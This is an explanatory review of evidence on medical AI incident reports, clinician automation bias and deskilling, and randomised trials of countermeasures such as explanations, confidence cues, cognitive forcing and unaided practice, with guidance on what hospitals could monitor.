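The FDA keeps MAUDE, a public database of reports about medical devices. Manufacturers and hospitals must report certain deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, while clinicians and patients can report voluntarily. In *More than algorithms* (2023), Lyell and colleagues analysed 266 events in the database from 2015 to October 2021 that involved machine-learning devices.

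| Finding | Share of the 266 events |
|---|---|
| Problem with the device | 93% |
| Problem with how people used it | 7% |
| Actual harm to a patient | 16% |
| Hazard that could have caused harm | 66% |

Most events began with the data that went into the device, such as a poor-quality image, rather than with the algorithm itself. Problems of use were about four times as likely to involve harm as problems with the device, but this does not establish that misuse is four times as dangerous, because harmless events may not be reported equally. Staff may report software that freezes even if nobody was hurt, because the fault is obvious. They have much less reason to report that a doctor relied on a wrong result if the patient came to no harm. The comparison also rests on only about 19 problems of use, 7% of the 266 events.

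#### The Reuters investigation

In *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries and misidentified body parts* (2026), Reuters examined reports and lawsuits about devices with AI. Its main case was the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The system's maker added AI to it in 2021.

Reuters found that the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the roughly three years before the change. Afterwards, the agency received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, and at least ten people were reportedly injured between late 2021 and November 2025. These counts come from unconfirmed reports in the FDA's database.

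The AI allegedly caused injuries. Some reports allege that the system showed instruments in the wrong place, and two patients who had strokes have sued in Texas. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the product, says there is no credible evidence of a causal link. It argues that the reports show only that surgeons were using the system when something went wrong.

The rise in reports is a good reason to investigate but does not settle the dispute. Surgeons may have used the system much more often after 2021, and publicity or litigation can also prompt reports. Even if the display was wrong, a report may not show whether the surgeon ignored other signs of the instrument's position (automation bias) or had no way of knowing about the error.

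#### Why the reports cannot give a rate of automation bias

Incident reports cannot be used to calculate a rate of automation bias, since they do not show how often clinicians saw wrong output or how often they accepted it because they relied on the software. MAUDE does not record how many times a device was used, and twenty reports would be alarming for 1,000 uses but might be unremarkable for ten million.

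A report also rarely records what the clinician relied on. If a radiologist misses a nodule that the software also missed, the report will probably not show whether she trusted the software or could not see the nodule.

The errors that matter most, those that clinicians accept, are the least likely to appear in incident reports. Suppose software misses 100 nodules. Radiologists notice 40 of the misses and report four of them as malfunctions. They accept the other 60, a few of which are discovered on later scans, and one of those is reported. The database would then contain five events, only one of them an accepted error, which would suggest that radiologists accept 20% of the software's misses when in this example they accept 60%.

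Utah's reporting rules have the same weakness. Doctronic must tell the state about any adverse outcome of which it "becomes aware". If a renewed drug harms a patient and she goes to an emergency department, the doctors there may never learn that an AI renewed it, and Doctronic may never hear about the harm.

Researchers can find such errors only by following patients whether or not anyone has reported a problem. MASAI did this by counting the cancers that appeared after a clear mammogram. In Utah, an evaluator could link each renewal to later hospital admissions and compare those admissions with those of similar patients whose own doctors renewed the same drugs.

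## Trials of ways to reduce over-reliance and skill loss

Researchers have tried to help clinicians catch more AI errors by changing what the screen shows, when the advice appears, how clinicians train and how often they work without AI. A change that makes clinicians reject more wrong advice may also make them reject more correct advice. Suppose software reads 1,000 X-rays and gets 100 wrong. A new warning raises the share of wrong outputs that radiologists reject from 40% to 60%, which prevents 20 errors. If it also raises the share of correct outputs they reject from 2% to 5%, it causes 27 new errors. Researchers who measured only over-reliance would call the warning a success, although patients would receive seven more wrong reports.

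### Changes to the display

An explanation might let a clinician see that an AI's wrong answer rests on a bad reason. But the coloured overlays that Jabbour and colleagues tested as explanations did not significantly reduce the harm from biased advice. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative design in AI conversations, cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task alone.

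Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested written explanations by randomly assigning 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases either alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. The ranges in the table cover outputs with correct and incorrect explanations.

| Output | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists followed a correct diagnosis | Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis | Change in accuracy against no AI, in points (95% confidence interval) |
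|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| List of five diagnoses with short justifications | 65% (first on the list) | 75–88% | 63–80% | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |

Radiologists followed GPT-4's wrong diagnoses about as often when it gave step-by-step reasoning as when it gave a bare answer, so the reasoning improved accuracy without clearly reducing over-reliance. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists to spot GPT-4's errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the list. Part of the gain in accuracy may come from GPT-4 itself, which was right more often when it reasoned step by step. The advantage over the bare answer remained after adjusting for this, but disappeared in the cases where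 all three formats were equally right or wrong. The figures for wrong diagnoses are rough because GPT-4 was wrong in only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format.

A display can also leave more of the decision to the clinician. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 228 American critical care physicians. Each physician chose fluids and blood-pressure drugs for up to six difficult written cases, one of them without AI. The AI either recommended one treatment, offered two or three to consider, or named one to three to avoid. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible choice in advance.

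| Advice | Physicians chose an optimal treatment | Expected result if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians did best with a single recommendation, and significantly better than with options to avoid, although Sivaraman and colleagues had expected the less prescriptive displays to limit over-reliance. No display led to significantly better decisions than working without AI. Physicians who saw a poor recommendation often chose a similar treatment, such as a slightly different amount of fluid, and these adjusted plans were much more likely to be optimal than plans further from the recommendation.

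Physicians still over-relied on the AI. They chose the exact treatment it recommended in 26.8% of cases when they could see the recommendation, compared with 8.0% when they couldn't, and the increase was similar for good and poor advice. Several physicians who saw options to consider found the conflicting suggestions confusing, so the extra choice demanded more attention.

A confidence score is meant to direct checking to the cases that need it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) randomised 72 physicians with AI training to see advice from ChatGPT-5.1 alone or with two extra cues. One cue showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests. The other was a confidence score for the advice on each case, averaged across three language models from different families and shown as a number and a traffic light. Three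 of the six cases contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the most encouraging result for a display designed to reduce automation bias. But the score combines cases with correct and wrong advice, so it doesn't show whether physicians rejected more errors, made better use of correct advice or both. The traffic light is also an automated output. If all the models make the same error, it will show green beside a wrong diagnosis, and a physician who trusts the light may check less than she would without it.

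### Changes to the order of work

Cognitive forcing means interrupting a quick decision so that the person has to think it through. Doctors used checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose before clinical AI. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice with three designs:

- The advice appears only if the user asks for it.
- The user gives an answer first, then sees the advice and may change the answer.
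- The user waits 30 seconds before the advice appears.

The 199 participants were online workers, not clinicians. Their task was to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a photographed meal, then choose a replacement. A simulated AI gave wrong answers for a quarter of the meals. The next table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient. The middle column is approximate because it is calculated from the published averages.

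| Condition | AI wrong | AI right | All meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 40% | 42% |
| AI with an explanation | 8% | 72% | 56% |
| AI with cognitive forcing | 27% | 67% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing reduced the share of wrong suggestions that participants followed from 64% to 48%. Wrong advice had lowered their accuracy by 41 points, and cognitive forcing recovered 19 of those points, yet overall accuracy hardly changed. A possible reason is that accuracy appears, by calculation, to have fallen about five points when the AI was right, although chance could explain a loss of that size. If the loss is real, the same designs would lower overall accuracy when used with more accurate software. With an AI that is wrong 5% of the time, the gain on wrong advice would add about one point to overall accuracy, and the loss on correct advice would subtract nearly five.

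The three designs did not differ significantly. Participants found them more complex than the ordinary display and tended to dislike and distrust the designs that reduced over-reliance most. A 30-second delay on each image would add 50 minutes for a radiologist reading 100 images. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, the forcing designs significantly improved answers given after wrong advice only among people who enjoy demanding mental work.

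Tests closer to clinical practice have had less favourable results. *AI Watchdog* cites research with 373 participants in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about the risk of violence in psychiatry. Everett and colleagues found no significant overall difference between physicians who answered before they saw the AI and those who saw it first. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions helped little once physicians had formed a hypothesis, so answering first may make clinicians less likely to accept correct advice as well as incorrect advice.

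Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's output also doesn't prevent people from deferring to it later. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology trainees rated mammograms and then reassessed them with AI. Some changed a rating because the AI pointed out something they had missed, and others because they trusted the AI more than their own first rating. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason.

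A stricter version requires the clinician to justify her decision in writing. Buçinca and colleagues did not test this, and its effect may depend on which decisions need a written reason. If the software requires a reason only when a radiologist overrides it, agreeing becomes easier than overriding. Requiring a reason whenever she agrees would have the opposite effect, but at most hospitals radiologists would then have to write a great deal about correct outputs.

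### Training on errors

Training might teach clinicians what the software's mistakes look like and let them experience trusting it wrongly. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review, recommends simulations with deliberately wrong AI recommendations, and time-outs when the AI's output conflicts with the patient's condition. A direct test of these proposals would randomise clinicians to such training or not, then measure months later how many wrong and correct outputs they reject in new cases.

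Training to reduce diagnostic error has had mixed results in settings without AI. According to *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, mental health professionals who learned about common reasoning errors made fewer mistakes in a randomised trial on bipolar disorder in children. In another study, training in cognitive forcing did not reduce medical students' errors. The successful trial used cases that targeted the errors participants had been taught about, so the benefit may not extend to other errors.

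The physicians in the traffic-light trial already had AI training, and the cues still improved their scores, so training had evidently not solved the problem. Training also takes clinicians away from patients, and a course full of dramatic AI failures could make them too suspicious of a good system.

### Sessions without AI

An obvious way to keep clinicians from losing skills they no longer use is to switch the software off at regular intervals. Chief Learning Officer's *Deskilling, AI and the questions we should be asking* (2026), an opinion piece, points out that pilots still practise manual landings although airlines rely heavily on automation. The comparison is a reason to try this in medicine, but it does not show how much practice a radiologist would need.

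In the Polish colonoscopy study, clinicians did nearly half of all procedures without AI. If AI caused the fall in detection, this unaided work did not prevent it. Unaided sessions might help more if clinicians received feedback on what they missed.

Unaided sessions can also harm patients. If AI raises adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points, as the pooled trials suggest, endoscopists working without it would miss adenomas in about eight more of every 100 patients. A hospital could avoid this in radiology by having the radiologist record her own reading before the software's mark appears. She would practise on every image, and the patient would still benefit from the software. An endoscopist would have to inspect the bowel twice to do the same, so practice on recorded procedures makes more sense.

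None of the trials above measured unaided performance after months of AI use, so none shows that a countermeasure prevented skill loss. The VietNamNet news article *AI có làm 'thoái hóa kỹ năng' bác sĩ?* likewise reports that clinical trials have not proved any strategy effective against skill loss.

A suitable trial would give AI to every participating centre, randomly assign half of the centres to have their endoscopists also practise regularly without it, and test all the endoscopists with the AI off a year later. Each group would need more than the 800 or so colonoscopies calculated earlier for a fall like the Polish one, because results from the same endoscopist resemble each other. If each endoscopist did 100 colonoscopies and the correlation between results from the same endoscopist were 0.02, each group would need about three times as many, or 2,400 colonoscopies by 24 endoscopists.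 Similarity between results from the same centre would raise the number further.

### What hospitals reported in 2026

Hospitals have started to act without waiting for such trials. In *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma*, Diaz (2026) reports that hospitals are adopting safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement. In *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine*, Dyrda (2026) reports that Banner Health's president of academic delivery warned that AI may be eroding clinical skills unnoticed, and said the organisation scrutinises every AI tool before trainees use it.

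Other leaders described the problem but no programme to address it. Tanner reports that Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health, told a conference that "everybody is uncomfortable" when the AI is not there, and asked which skills clinicians need to keep. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Nursing leaders urge caution as AI spreads in care*, Marc Benoy of Summa Health warned that nurses who adopt AI without proper training may come to overtrust it.

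These accounts are evidence of what the hospitals do and what concerns them, but they don't show that the measures help. To find out whether scrutiny of tools protects trainees, Banner Health would have to compare its trainees' unaided performance with that of similar trainees elsewhere. NSW Health's *AI system implementation issues and risk mitigation*, an Australian evidence review, likewise notes that many of the solutions it lists are theoretical or come from expert opinion and policy, and that health systems have not tested them.

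### What a hospital could monitor

A hospital that adopts a countermeasure can at least check its effect locally. The overall override rate is the easiest figure to collect, but it is ambiguous because it mixes the software's error rate *e* with the shares of wrong and correct outputs that clinicians reject, *c* and *w*:

override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *w*

Three departments could each override 300 of 10,000 outputs (3%) and get very different results. The numbers below are illustrative and assume that whenever a department overrides a wrong output, it reaches the correct answer.

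| Department | Wrong outputs | Wrong outputs rejected | Correct outputs rejected | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 250 | 50 | 300 |
| B | 500 | 50 | 250 | 700 |
| C | 200 | 150 | 150 | 200 |

Department A's radiologists prevent 200 errors, B's add 200, and C's make no difference to the total. Working conditions also affect the override rate. *SimClinician* (2025) cites research in which physicians rejected more algorithmic advice when under mental strain, and the wording of the advice changed how often they overrode it. A rise in overrides during a busy winter may therefore have nothing to do with the software.

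A hospital learns more if it separates decisions made when the software was right from those made when it was wrong. *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026) is a model for this. In this study of voice box disease, clinicians assessed cases unaided and then again with AI.

| Change after AI | Software right (536 assessments) | Software wrong (264 assessments) |
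|---|---|---|
| Wrong to right | 94 (17.5%) | 5 (1.9%) |
| Right to wrong | 15 (2.8%) | 28 (10.6%) |

Accuracy rose by seven percentage points overall but fell by nearly nine points on the cases that the software got wrong. Some of these changes would probably have occurred on any second reading, since 15 new errors occurred even though the advice was correct.

These measurements depend on reliable reference labels. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) replaced the original labels on 27 clear-cut images with an independent radiologist standard. Measured over-reliance on the AI for those images fell from 11.4% to 7.8%, although the participants' answers were the same. In every case of over-reliance that remained under the new standard, the participant missed disease that the AI had also missed.

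Follow-up scans can provide some evidence about who was right when a radiologist and an AI disagreed. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) tracked disagreements about pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung. When a patient had a follow-up scan after a radiologist rejected an AI warning, radiologist and AI agreed that the new scan showed a clot in about 31% of cases and no clot in about 65%. This can't settle who was right at first, because a clot can form or dissolve between scans, and patients who return for another scan are not typical.

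Inserting test errors provides known answers much sooner, but a small number gives only a rough estimate of how often a radiologist rejects wrong outputs. If a radiologist rejects 12 of 20, the estimate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 39% to 78%. With 100 test errors, the interval narrows to about 50% to 69%, but inserting one per working day would take roughly five months. The hospital should also include equally difficult cases with correct outputs, because otherwise a radiologist who became suspicious of every output would appear to have improved.

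Tests of unaided performance also need enough cases. Suppose radiologists find 80% of nodules before the AI is launched, and the hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 70%. It would need about 290 nodule readings in each round of testing, or about 30 from each of ten radiologists, and somewhat more if their results vary widely. The radiologists should also read normal images, and work under a realistic time limit, because a department could keep its detection rate by reading more slowly or raising more false alarms. The annual downtime drill that the Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends would be a convenient time to run the test.
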